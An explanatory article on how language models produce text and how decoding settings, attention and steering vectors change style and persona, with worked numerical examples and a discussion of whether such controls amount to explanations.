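# Changing a language model's style and persona through decoding settings, attention and steering vectors, and what these controls explain

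## How a language model writes, and what explaining it would mean

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Software around the model then picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. ChatGPT, Claude and other chat assistants produce their replies this way.

Developers set the general manner of a language model's replies through training, which is slow and expensive. People can also change how a model sounds, or which character it presents, without further training. They can alter how the software picks the next word, make chosen parts of the text count for more, or add a list of numbers (a steering vector) to the calculation while it runs. Each of these controls changes the text at least some of the time. It is harder to tell whether a control that works also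 explains why the model writes as it does. Researchers have argued about that since 2019, first over attention and later over steering vectors, and the arguments are hard to follow without knowing roughly what happens between a prompt and a reply.

### From a prompt to the next word

Given the prompt "The food was", the software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. This prompt has three tokens, one per word, though a rarer word might be split into several. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chat assistants. The paper's English–German translation system had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. For each token in the prompt, the model looks up a list of numbers, 512 of them in that system. It also adds numbers that encode each token's position, because nothing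 else in the design records word order.

From here on the model works only with these lists. The list it computes for a given token at a given layer is an activation. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with 512 dimensions, which is why researchers talk about "directions" in a model, meaning ways to move that point.

The activations pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two jobs. Its attention heads carry information from one token to another, so that the activation at "was" can come to hold something about "food". A small network, the MLP, then transforms each token's activation separately. Both parts add their result to the existing activation and overwrite nothing:

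new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this running total as a shared channel, the residual stream, which every component reads from and writes to. The activation after any layer therefore equals the starting list plus everything the layers have written so far. A steering vector is another list added to this total, in the same way that a layer adds its output.

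Attention takes a little more work. Vaswani and colleagues define it in one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

A head multiplies every token's activation by three tables of trained numbers, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. In a filing cabinet, the query would be a search term, the key the label on a drawer, and the value the drawer's contents. The product QKᵀ compares each query with each key by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, so a query and a key that point the same way get a high score. Dividing the scores by the square root of d_k, the length of a key, keeps them from growing merely because the keys are long. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would make training stall. The softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, called attention weights, which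 the head uses to take a weighted sum of the values.

Suppose a head at "was" has the query (2, 0, 1, 0), and the keys are (0, 1, 0, 1) for "The", (2, 1, 0, 0) for "food" and (1, 0, 0, 1) for "was" itself. The scores are 0, 4 and 2. The head divides them by 2, the square root of the number of entries in each key, and gets 0, 2 and 1. The softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each of these, giving 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each result by their total. The attention weights are 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. If the values are (1, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2), the head's output is 0.090 × (1, 0) + 0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2), or about (2.75, 0.49). Most of this output comes from "food". Another table of trained numbers converts it into a vector that the head adds to the activation at "was".

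A model that writes from left to right must not use words it has not yet written. Each head therefore sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives that token a weight of zero. A layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the 2017 system, each with its own tables. An attention map is a grid of one head's weights for every pair of tokens.

After the last layer, the model uses the activation at the final token to score every token in its vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. The vocabulary has one row of trained numbers per token, and, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write it out, the logit of a token is the final activation multiplied entry by entry with that token's row and summed. Shrink the final activation to two numbers, say (2, 1), and the vocabulary to four words:

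| Token | Its row | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | (1, 1) | 3 | 64.4% |
| good | (1, 0) | 2 | 23.7% |
| yummy | (0, 1) | 1 | 8.7% |
| exquisite | (1, −2) | 0 | 3.2% |

The probabilities come from the same softmax as before. For logits z, the probability of token i is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here the four powers of e are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 31.19. Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, so adding five to every logit would change nothing. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is always about 2.7 times as likely.

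The model's own calculation ends with this list. A separate routine then picks the token, either by always taking the most likely one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Settings such as temperature and top-p reshape or trim the list before the draw. In a random draw from the unaltered list, "delicious" would come up about two times in three and "exquisite" about once in 31.

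The loop then repeats. If the model draws "yummy", the next run starts from "The food was yummy", and the activations and attention weights of this fourth token affect everything after it. A chatty sentence is now more likely, and an unusual draw early on can set the tone of a paragraph even though nobody changed the prompt or the model. Most language models write strictly in this order, but a few do not. For example, Steerling-8B, built by Madsen and colleagues, starts from a block of blanks and fills them in.

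### Where a user can step in

The walk from prompt to token passes five places at which someone can change the outcome.

| Place | What changes | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text that the model continues, for instance by adding "Answer formally" | Typing |
| Weights | The trained numbers, through further training | Example texts and computing time |
| Attention weights | The shares that heads give to chosen tokens | Access to the model's insides while it runs |
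| Activations | The running totals between layers, for instance through a steering vector | Access to the model's insides while it runs |
| Picking the next token | The probabilities, or the rule for drawing from them | A setting such as temperature |

Changing the prompt or the weights affects every later step of the calculation, but changing how the next token is drawn has no effect inside the model until the next run, when the chosen token becomes part of the input.

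The word "parameter" is used for two of these rows. Vaswani and colleagues use it in the usual research sense, for trained numbers such as the tables that produce queries and keys. A model with "8B" in its name has about eight billion of them. User guides often call temperature a parameter too, though it is a single number that a person sets and training doesn't change. "Weights" and "decoding settings" are clearer names. Changing the weights changes the model itself, while changing a decoding setting affects only how tokens are drawn.

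Style and persona also need separating. Style is the wording of a text, such as its formality, length or tone. "The food was exquisite" and "The food was yummy" give the same opinion in two styles. Persona is the character that a model presents, with its traits and its description of itself. A model that introduces itself as a retired ship's cook and grumbles about modern kitchens is presenting a persona, and the cook could grumble in slang or in stiff formal prose. (Some writers use the word for the other side of the conversation. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, mean by "user persona" the age, background or mood that a model's output responds to in the person using it.)

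### What would count as an explanation

A plausible explanation of a model's output can still be wrong about that model on that occasion. Suppose the model writes "The food was exquisite". Many people would accept the explanation that the prompt resembles the opening of a restaurant review and reviewers like grand adjectives, but the model might have chosen the word for another reason.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the distinction the form that later work relies on. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. For example, a program that learns from explanations people have written will produce explanations that sound like people's, regardless of what happened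 in the model it is supposed to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg warn of a practical harm, using the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

Asking people to rate explanations cannot test faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people doesn't test faithfulness either, as an example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In their example, a tool supposedly highlights the words a model relied on, but it highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust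 answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show which words the model relied on.

In practice, researchers check for consequences that a faithful explanation ought to have. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind these checks. The first is that two models which make the same decisions reason alike, so a method should explain them alike. The second is that a model handles similar inputs by similar reasoning. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others, so deleting the parts identified as important in an explanation should change the output. They did not fully endorse these assumptions, which are nearly impossible to satisfy in full. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They therefore asked for a scale of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no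 verdict.

Madsen and colleagues propose a more quantitative test, in which an explanation should predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated margin. If it attributes 1.5 of the logit for "delicious" to "food", then removing "food" should lower that logit by about 1.5. A drop of 1.4 would be a small error. They also require the intervention to be of a kind that occurred in training. If no training text had a gap in it, the model's output on a text with a gap may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the role of the missing word.

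### Prediction and control without explanation

Prediction often passes for explanation. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a trait, such as formality, from a model's activations. It may be very accurate, and its output may predict the tone of the reply. But as Madsen and colleagues point out, a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model doesn't use the feature. *Representation Without Control* (2026) likewise argues that a signal can be readable from the activations without causally affecting the output, so reading a trait and then changing it is a stricter test than doing either alone.

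The other is control, and lithium is a famous example from medicine. Psychiatrists have used it against bipolar disorder for about three-quarters of a century. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, recounts that John Cade tried it on about a dozen patients with mania because of a theory about uric acid that turned out to be completely false. Mogens Schou later found, working with dogs, that lithium was safe as long as its level in the blood stayed within a certain range, and he found the range by trial. Doctors today know what dose to give and what to watch for, but they do not know how the drug works. Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025), in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, review candidates from cell signalling to the immune system and the body's daily rhythms without settling on one, and Belmaker concludes that a large body of biochemical research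 has produced no proven mechanism. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug that is safe and shows some efficacy even if its mechanism is unknown, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, a review of methods for finding such mechanisms.

A treatment can work without showing what causes the illness. Lithium's success is no evidence that mania is a shortage of lithium. Two epilepsy drugs, valproate and carbamazepine, stabilise mood too, as do several antipsychotics, and researchers have found no mechanism that they all share.

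James Woodward's account of causal explanation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), makes sense of such cases. On his view, C causes E if changing C, and nothing else that affects E, would change E. To explain E is to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The entry's example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Coulomb's law, together with the wire's shape and charge, gives the strength of the field. The same law gives the field for a wire bent into a loop or flattened into a sheet. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation because repainting the wire would not change the field.

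Explanation, on this account, comes in degrees. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling stone after a given number of seconds. Newton's law of gravitation explains more, because it also covers how the stone would fall if the Earth were heavier or the stone much higher up. Other philosophers tie explanation to mechanism, and hold that a randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without revealing anything about the mechanism, the steps in between. But few of them require every detail. "Smoking causes lung cancer" explains a great deal without listing each carcinogen, and an account of a model's tone need not mention eight billion weights.

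Suppose that adding a vector to a model's activations makes its replies formal. On Woodward's account, this explains why the altered replies are formal, because we know what they would have been like without the vector. It doesn't explain why the unaltered model writes formally to a lawyer and casually to a friend, because something other than an added vector makes the difference there.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that research on language models repeatedly uses evidence about one of these questions to answer another. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three rungs. The lowest is association, such as finding that certain activations occur together with the model refusing a request. The second is intervention, such as finding that changing those activations changes how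 often the model refuses. The highest is the counterfactual, a claim about a single case, such as that a particular harmful reply would have been a refusal if the activations had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above.

Joshi and colleagues also checked how often the wording of papers suggests more than the evidence supports. They marked 186 claims in 50 papers on the internal workings of models, and roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. The count depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes", and they blame an immature vocabulary more than bad findings. Still, a reader who sees a claim like "the model has a formality direction" should ask what the experimenters did.

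This may not matter to someone who just wants polite emails. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic school, represented by Nanda and colleagues (2025), which judges work on model internals by results on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would fit the test result but fail elsewhere. That seems right to the extent that people use a control beyond the cases they tried it on, which they nearly always do.

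### Four questions to put to a control

One test of an explanation is whether it predicts the model's behaviour in new cases. An explanation that fits only the prompts used to build it may reflect an accidental feature of those prompts. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a demanding check, in which people must predict the model's output from only the input and the explanation. Failures are fairly common even on simpler checks. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question.

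Reading a trait off a model's activations does not show that the model itself uses what was read, for the same reasons that apply to probes. Changing the trait gives stronger evidence, but it is still not conclusive. An outside intervention can alter the tone by a route that the model's ordinary computation never takes, much as a drug may relieve a symptom without acting on its cause. Joshi and colleagues call what a successful intervention reveals a "control handle".

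*Would a different account fit equally well?* In the toy vocabulary, two different vectors can have the same effect on the gap between two words. With the final activation at (2, 1), "exquisite" trails "yummy" by one logit. Adding (3, 0) moves the activation to (5, 1), and adding (0, −1) moves it to (2, 0). Either change puts "exquisite" two logits ahead. Anyone who compared only those two words could call either vector "the formality direction" and would have no evidence against the other. But the vectors affect the remaining words differently, so the probability of "exquisite" is about 3.5 per cent with (3, 0), hardly more than before, and 32 per cent with (0, −1).

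A quantity is identifiable when one value fits the evidence better than any other. More varied evidence helps to identify it. If cheerful texts in a collection are always about holidays, no analysis of that collection can separate cheerfulness from holidays, and Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic in general. In real models, researchers have found a single direction that makes a model refuse requests or stop refusing them, but Barez and colleagues warn that this does not show that the model represents refusal only through that direction.

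Every control has limits, and understanding a control includes knowing them. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, until it is stretched too far and breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a far wider range, though it also fails in extreme conditions. A control over style might also work on other topics, in longer conversations, at stronger settings or on other models. Transfer to other models is less certain than it may seem because, as Madsen and colleagues note, models with the same accuracy can yield contradictory explanations for the same input. If a control that makes one model formal also worked on ten others, it would be more useful. On Woodward's account, however, it would not give a deeper explanation, because we would know no more than before about what the first model's formality depends on.

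## Temperature, top-p and other decoding settings

Choosing the next token is the last step in generating a reply and the easiest for an outsider to alter. For years, most commercial interfaces let developers alter it by adding a number to the request. Each decoding setting rescales the logits from one step, removes some of them or adjusts a few before the software draws a token.

### Temperature

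Temperature is a positive number, T, by which the software divides every logit before it applies the softmax:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A lower T widens the gaps between the logits, which gives the leading tokens more of the probability, and a higher T does the opposite. For example, the four words that might follow "The food was" have logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and dividing by T = 0.5 makes these 6, 4, 2 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives 403.4, 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which total 466.4, so "delicious" gets 403.4/466.4, or 86.5 per cent.

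| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 3 | 86.5% | 64.4% | 45.5% |
| good | 2 | 11.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% |
| yummy | 1 | 1.6% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| exquisite | 0 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| Effective number of words | | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The bottom row measures how spread out each column's probabilities are. It is the number of equally likely words that would give the same uncertainty, calculated as exp(−Σ p ln p). Four equally likely words would score 4, and a single certain word would score 1.

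The words are in the same order in every column because a token with logit z₁ is e^((z₁−z₂)/T) times as likely as one with logit z₂, and this ratio exceeds one at every temperature if z₁ is larger. As T falls towards zero, the top token's share approaches 100 per cent. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software always takes the top token instead, which is called greedy decoding. As T rises without limit, each of the four words approaches 25 per cent.

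Raising the temperature makes every unlikely word more likely, whatever its tone, so it doesn't favor grander prose in particular. Going from T = 0.5 to T = 2 makes "exquisite" about 47 times as likely, but it also makes "yummy" about ten times as likely, and "yummy" remains the more likely of the two.

Applying temperature T is equivalent to raising each T = 1 probability to the power 1/T, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. A reader can therefore calculate the other columns from the T = 1 column without running the model.

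Temperature keeps the ranking of candidates fixed for each token, but not for whole replies. Suppose the first word of a reply is A with probability 60 per cent or B with 40 per cent, and that ten equally likely continuations follow A but only one follows B. At T = 1 the most likely reply starts with B, at 40 per cent, against 6 per cent for each of the others. At T = 0 (greedy decoding) the software always takes A, so it never produces the reply that was most probable at T = 1.

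### Trimming the list and favouring words

Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. Suppose 50,000 unsuitable tokens each have a logit 15 below that of the best token. Together they are about 1.5 per cent as likely as the best token at T = 1, but about 28 times as likely at T = 2, which makes the text incoherent. Top-k, top-p and min-p guard against this by excluding the least likely tokens.

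Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, drops the others and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 2, "delicious" gets 73 per cent and "good" gets 27. The drawback is that k stays the same whether two words or two hundred would make sense next.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps a varying number of tokens. The software adds up probabilities, starting with the most likely token, and stops as soon as the total reaches p. With p = 0.9 at T = 1, the running total is 64.4 per cent after one word, 88.1 after two and 96.8 after three, so the software keeps three words and drops "exquisite". After rescaling, the three words have probabilities of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent. Software usually applies temperature first, so temperature affects how many words top-p keeps. At T = 0.5, the same p keeps only two words. At T = 2, it keeps all four, because the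 first three add up to only 89.8 per cent.

Min-p sets its cutoff relative to the most likely token, so a min-p of 0.1 drops every token less than a tenth as likely as that one. In the example at T = 1, the cutoff is 6.4 per cent, and the same three words remain. The difference from top-p is clear when the distribution has a long, flat tail. If one token has a probability of 50 per cent and 500 others have 0.1 per cent each, a top-p of 0.9 keeps 400 of the unlikely tokens, while a min-p of 0.1 keeps none of them.

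None of these cuts can move a word up the order. Repetition penalties can, because they lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. The common form is

$$z_i' = z_i - a\,c_i - b\,[c_i>0]$$

where c is the number of times the token has appeared, a is the frequency penalty, and b is the presence penalty, which applies once however often the token occurred. If "delicious" has appeared twice and both penalties are 0.5, its logit falls from 3 to 1.5 and its probability from 64 to 29 per cent. "Good" now leads with 47.

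Another version of the penalty divides a positive logit by a factor such as 1.2 and multiplies a negative one by it. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the size of this penalty, even though it doesn't change the probabilities before the penalty is applied. For example, adding five to every logit turns a logit of 3 into 8, which raises its penalty from 0.5 to 1.3.

Logit bias is the most direct of these controls. The user names a token and a number, and the software adds the number to that token's logit at every step. A bias of +3 on "exquisite" raises its probability from 3 per cent to 40, level with "delicious", and a large negative bias in effect bans a word. It is the only decoding setting that can favour grand words over childish ones, but the user has to list them. The bias also applies wherever the token could occur, so the model may describe the weather and the parking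 as exquisite too. Formality also depends on sentence length, contractions and who addresses whom, which no list of favoured tokens captures.

### Effects on style and personality

Many people think temperature controls creativity, which would make it a control over style. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) tested this in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of human-written texts, including fiction, journalism and academic prose, and asked for a continuation in the same style. They then compared each continuation with the rest of the human text, using a technique that the linguist Douglas Biber developed in the 1980s. It combines 67 features of grammar and vocabulary into six dimensions, such as narrative versus non-narrative. They ran models at temperatures of 0 and 1 and repeated the test in Czech with a separate set of eight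 dimensions.

They found no systematic effect of temperature in either language. In English, most models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had similar styles at T = 0 and T = 1. Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. When ChatGPT's long system prompt replaced a short request to continue the text, GPT-3.5 Turbo's style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own style under the short request.

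Milička and colleagues found no systematic effect of temperature, but it did make a difference in some cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo, in a mode that simply continues text, imitated the English originals very well at T = 1 but ranked second to last of all the set-ups at T = 0. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo resembled each other at T = 1 but differed at T = 0. In Czech, texts written at the same temperature often grouped together, which suggests that temperature had some influence there. Some models also repeated one Czech sentence or paragraph indefinitely at T = 0, and Milička and colleagues had to exclude those cases. Because endless repetition is a drastic change of style, the comparison omits some of the largest effects.

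Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave six models with 7 to 13 billion weights a standard 60-statement questionnaire that measures the "Big Five" personality traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. They prompted each model to respond to each statement like a human taking the test, with a single number from 1 to 5, and repeated the test at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. As temperature rose, neuroticism scores fell (a correlation of −0.59) and extraversion scores rose (+0.50). The other three traits showed no significant trend.

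Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou draw a parallel with research in which extraverted people score as more creative and neurotic people as less so. But a higher temperature can also change a questionnaire score simply by flattening the probabilities of the answers, which pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Suppose the logits for the answers 1 to 5 are 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1. The most likely answer is 1 at every temperature, but the average answer is 1.16 at T = 0.5, 1.55 at T = 1 and 2.09 at T = 2, and it approaches 3 as the temperature keeps rising. This could account for both the rise in extraversion and the fall in neuroticism only if extraversion started below the midpoint and neuroticism above it. Either way, the evidence is thin, because each model answered each statement only once per temperature, temperature accounted for only about a third of the variation in neuroticism and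 a quarter in extraversion, and answers became erratic above T = 0.5. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

Two studies from 2026 looked at personas and measured the spread of answers as well as the average. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) repeated a survey in which 598 people rated how strongly they would express emotions such as pride, guilt and friendliness in everyday situations. Six models took on the persona of someone from the United States, Mexico or Chile and answered each question 190 times on a six-point scale. By the same measure as the bottom row of the table above, human answers were spread over the equivalent of about five equally likely points on the scale, and the models' answers over about three.

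When the researchers raised each model's temperature to the highest value that still gave coherent text, only Qwen's and DeepSeek's answers became significantly more varied. No model came systematically closer to the human pattern, and Qwen moved further from it. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Phi-3, a small model that was asked to answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey as different personas, such as a German, a conservative or a woman. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the average variance of its answers only from 0.068 to 0.078, and they remained too uniform. The answers matched those of real respondents slightly better, but more of them fitted none of the options.

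These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Biber's dimensions average over hundreds of words. Swapping "delicious" for "good" leaves the pronouns, verb tenses and sentence structure unchanged, so a text's wording can vary a lot with hardly any change in style. A questionnaire turns each answer into a number, so flattening the probabilities shifts the average directly. How much the spread grows depends on how lopsided the probabilities were at first. If the most likely answer on a six-point scale leads each of the others by 8 logits, it gets 99.8 per cent at T = 1 and still gets 92 per cent at T = 2. With a full vocabulary, the model would start producing nonsense tokens before the temperature was high enough to produce human variety.

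The fixed ranking also explains why more variety did not improve agreement with people, since extra randomness makes the model choose its next-ranked answers more often. When playing an American, all six models expressed emotions that tie people together, such as friendliness, more strongly overall than emotions that set a person apart, such as pride and frustration. The Americans in the survey did the reverse, and raising the temperature did not make any model match their order. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the models favoured the wrong answers and were not just sampling too narrowly.

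### Models guessing their own temperature

A wild style is poor evidence of a high temperature if high temperatures don't reliably produce one. An experiment on whether models can report on themselves showed this. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had asked models to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether their own temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection under their "lightweight" definition, which requires that a model accurately describe an internal state and that the state itself cause the description.

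*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares this to taking someone's temperature while they sleep and showing them the reading when they wake. The person can correctly say that they have a fever, but so could anyone else who saw the reading. Song and colleagues therefore say that a model introspects only if it can find out about its own states more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation.

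One study tested four models from OpenAI and Google at temperatures from 0 to 2. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one or simply a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), and the model then had to say whether its temperature was high or low. Every model nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also answered "high" more often for imaginary animals than for elephants. In a second test, models judged whether sentences had been written at a low temperature (0.5 or less) or a high one (1.5 or more). They did no better than chance, and no better on their own sentences than on those of other models.

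The result makes sense, because the model receives the chosen token but not the setting used to choose it. A single token can be evidence of the temperature, since "exquisite" is 47 times as likely at T = 2 as at T = 0.5, but only when compared with the probabilities the model gave. The models' answers instead followed the tone of the sentence, which one word in the prompt had set. The explanation "My temperature is probably high, because this sentence is so whimsical" is plausible but not faithful. Song and colleagues do not rule out that larger models could do better.

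### What commercial interfaces still allow

Developers who pay for access to the leading models are losing these settings. Anthropic, which makes Claude, took its first step in August 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 stopped accepting temperature and top-p in the same request, according to its *Release Notes* (2025). Starting with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, requests fail if they set temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the same rule for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and warn that Haiku 5.5, released in October, can return the same error. LiteLLM, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, also documents it for Claude Fable 5.1. In August 2026, Anthropic removed the three settings from its official Python software.

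The news site AI Beat (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to leave the settings out and "use prompting to guide the model's behavior". It also reports, without quoting Anthropic, that the company considered the settings a poor way to control output. According to AI Beat, many programs set the temperature to 0 to get the same answer every time, and all of them broke.

In place of temperature, Anthropic offers an effort setting, which it calls the primary control for steering Claude Opus 5. It has five levels, from "low" to "max". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the default as "high" for Claude Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 and "medium" for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. When Anthropic added the "xhigh" level in April 2026, it described the setting as a trade-off between reasoning and speed on hard problems. Effort controls how much work the model does before it answers, not how the software draws from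 the probabilities, so it is not a decoding setting in the sense used here.

OpenAI restricted these settings earlier, fixing temperature and top-p at 1 in its first reasoning models in 2024. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an effort setting and a separate verbosity setting, which makes answers shorter or longer and can be "low", "medium" or "high". Verbosity is the only one of these controls named after a feature of style. Later GPT-5 models accepted a temperature again, but only with reasoning switched off. Google has been more permissive. TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide for programmers, includes sample code that sends Gemini 3.1 Pro a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.9. But Google advised developers to leave the temperature of its Gemini 3 models at 1, because lower values could cause loops or worse answers. People who run an open-weight model on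 their own machines can still use whatever settings they like.

Some older Claude models, such as Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, still accept these settings, but Anthropic warns that its text watermark may be unreliable on them if temperature, top-p or top-k is not at its default. The watermark, which Anthropic now puts in Claude's text, is a statistical pattern from which the company can estimate whether Claude helped to write a passage. The researcher Sebastian Raschka explains that a secret key and the preceding tokens steer the seemingly random choice among the likely candidates. The watermark should therefore be less reliable at low temperatures, where there is hardly any choice left to steer. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that readers cannot tell watermarked text from other text, so by the company's account, changing how tokens are drawn throughout a text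 leaves Claude's style the same.

### What changing a setting reveals

Judged by the four questions from the previous section, temperature is an unusual control because its effect on a single step is known exactly. The formula gives the new probabilities for any model, prompt and value of T. But the effect on style also depends on how thousands of draws build on each other, so the formula could not have predicted that GPT-3.5 Turbo would be among the best imitators at one temperature and among the worst at another.

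Nothing inside the model corresponds to the temperature setting. For a given prompt, the activations that produce the first token of a reply are identical at T = 0.5 and T = 2. Later activations differ only because the earlier tokens differ, and typing those same tokens into the prompt would produce the same activations.

Readers also cannot determine a model's temperature from its text alone, even with unlimited output. A model with logits of 6, 4, 2 and 0 at T = 2 has the same probabilities as one with logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0 at T = 1, so a confident model at a high temperature looks the same as a less confident model at an ordinary one. A logit bias raises the same problem for a single word, since frequent use of "exquisite" could come from training or from a bias set in the request.

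Raising the temperature can show a user which words the model ranked second and third. This is useful when the interface hides the probabilities, but a user who can see them doesn't need to sample to learn the ranking. On Woodward's account of explanation, the temperature setting explains why a reply is repetitive or erratic, because a different value would have made it less so. It doesn't explain why the model gave "delicious" a score of 3 and "exquisite" a score of 0.

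Temperature is more useful for ruling out explanations. A trait that appears in one reply may be due to chance in sampling, but if it persists across a hundred samples at different temperatures, the cause must lie in the logits or in whatever produced them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found this kind of persistence in the American persona's leaning towards emotions that connect people.

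## What an attention map shows and leaves out

Unlike temperature, attention is part of the calculation that produces the logits. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can save the attention weights and plot them as a map. The map seems to show which parts of the text the model used to choose the next word. Much of the dispute over whether it explains that choice is about what the map leaves out.

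### Making and reading a map

The attention weights calculated earlier for one head at "was" in "The food was" form the bottom row of that head's map. The other rows come from the same calculation with the queries at the other tokens. If the query at "food" is (0, 2, 0, 2), its scores are 4 for "The" and 2 for "food". Halving these scores and applying the softmax gives weights of 0.731 and 0.269. "The" comes first, so it can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1.

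| Token gathering information | from "The" | from "food" | from "was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | – | – |
| food | 0.731 | 0.269 | – |
| was | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 |

The 0.731 means that "food" drew mostly on "The", not the other way round. Each row sums to one, but a column need not. A column with high numbers all the way down means that many later tokens drew on the same earlier one, and it appears as a dark vertical stripe in a shaded picture.

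For longer texts, people use a viewer. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) introduced one called BertViz. One view shows the sentence twice, side by side, and draws a line from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Thicker lines mean higher attention weights, and different colours mean different heads. Another view shows a thumbnail of every head's map, and a third shows which entries of a single head's query and key produced each score.

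The thumbnails are necessary because a model makes one map per head in every layer. BERT-Large, an early Google model, has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 384 maps for each input. A chat model also adds a row to every map with each token it writes.

Many published pictures avoid this problem by averaging the heads. If one head out of 16 gives "food" an attention weight of 0.90 and the other 15 give it 0.02 each, the average is 0.075, the same as if all 16 heads had given it 0.075. Averaging also counts a head that adds a great deal to the activation the same as one that adds almost nothing.

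### Heads with a readable job

Some individual heads have attention maps that are easy to interpret. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) reports that head 11 of layer 4 in the small version of GPT-2 attends mainly to the previous token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already occurred. They attend to the token that followed an earlier instance of the current token and make that token more likely to come next. If a story has mentioned "Captain Ahab", an induction head at the next "Captain" attends to "Ahab".

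An induction head cannot continue a repeated sequence alone. In the sequence A B C A B, the head at the second B has to attend to C, but C's own activation at first has no information about the tokens before it. Barez and colleagues explain that a head in an earlier layer, which attends to the previous token, copies information about the first B into the activation at C. The induction head then attends to C because of that information. Its attention map shows a strong link from the second B to C but not the earlier copying step that made the link possible.

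*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads in all eight small models it examined. On a scale where a random head would score about 0.01, the best head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98.

Successor heads are attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or one number into the next. *Successor Heads* (2023) identified them by their output. It counted a head if, for more than half of the items tested, the head raised the next item's score more than that of any other item in the series. An attention map could not have identified these heads, because a head that only copied "Monday" would attend to it just as strongly.

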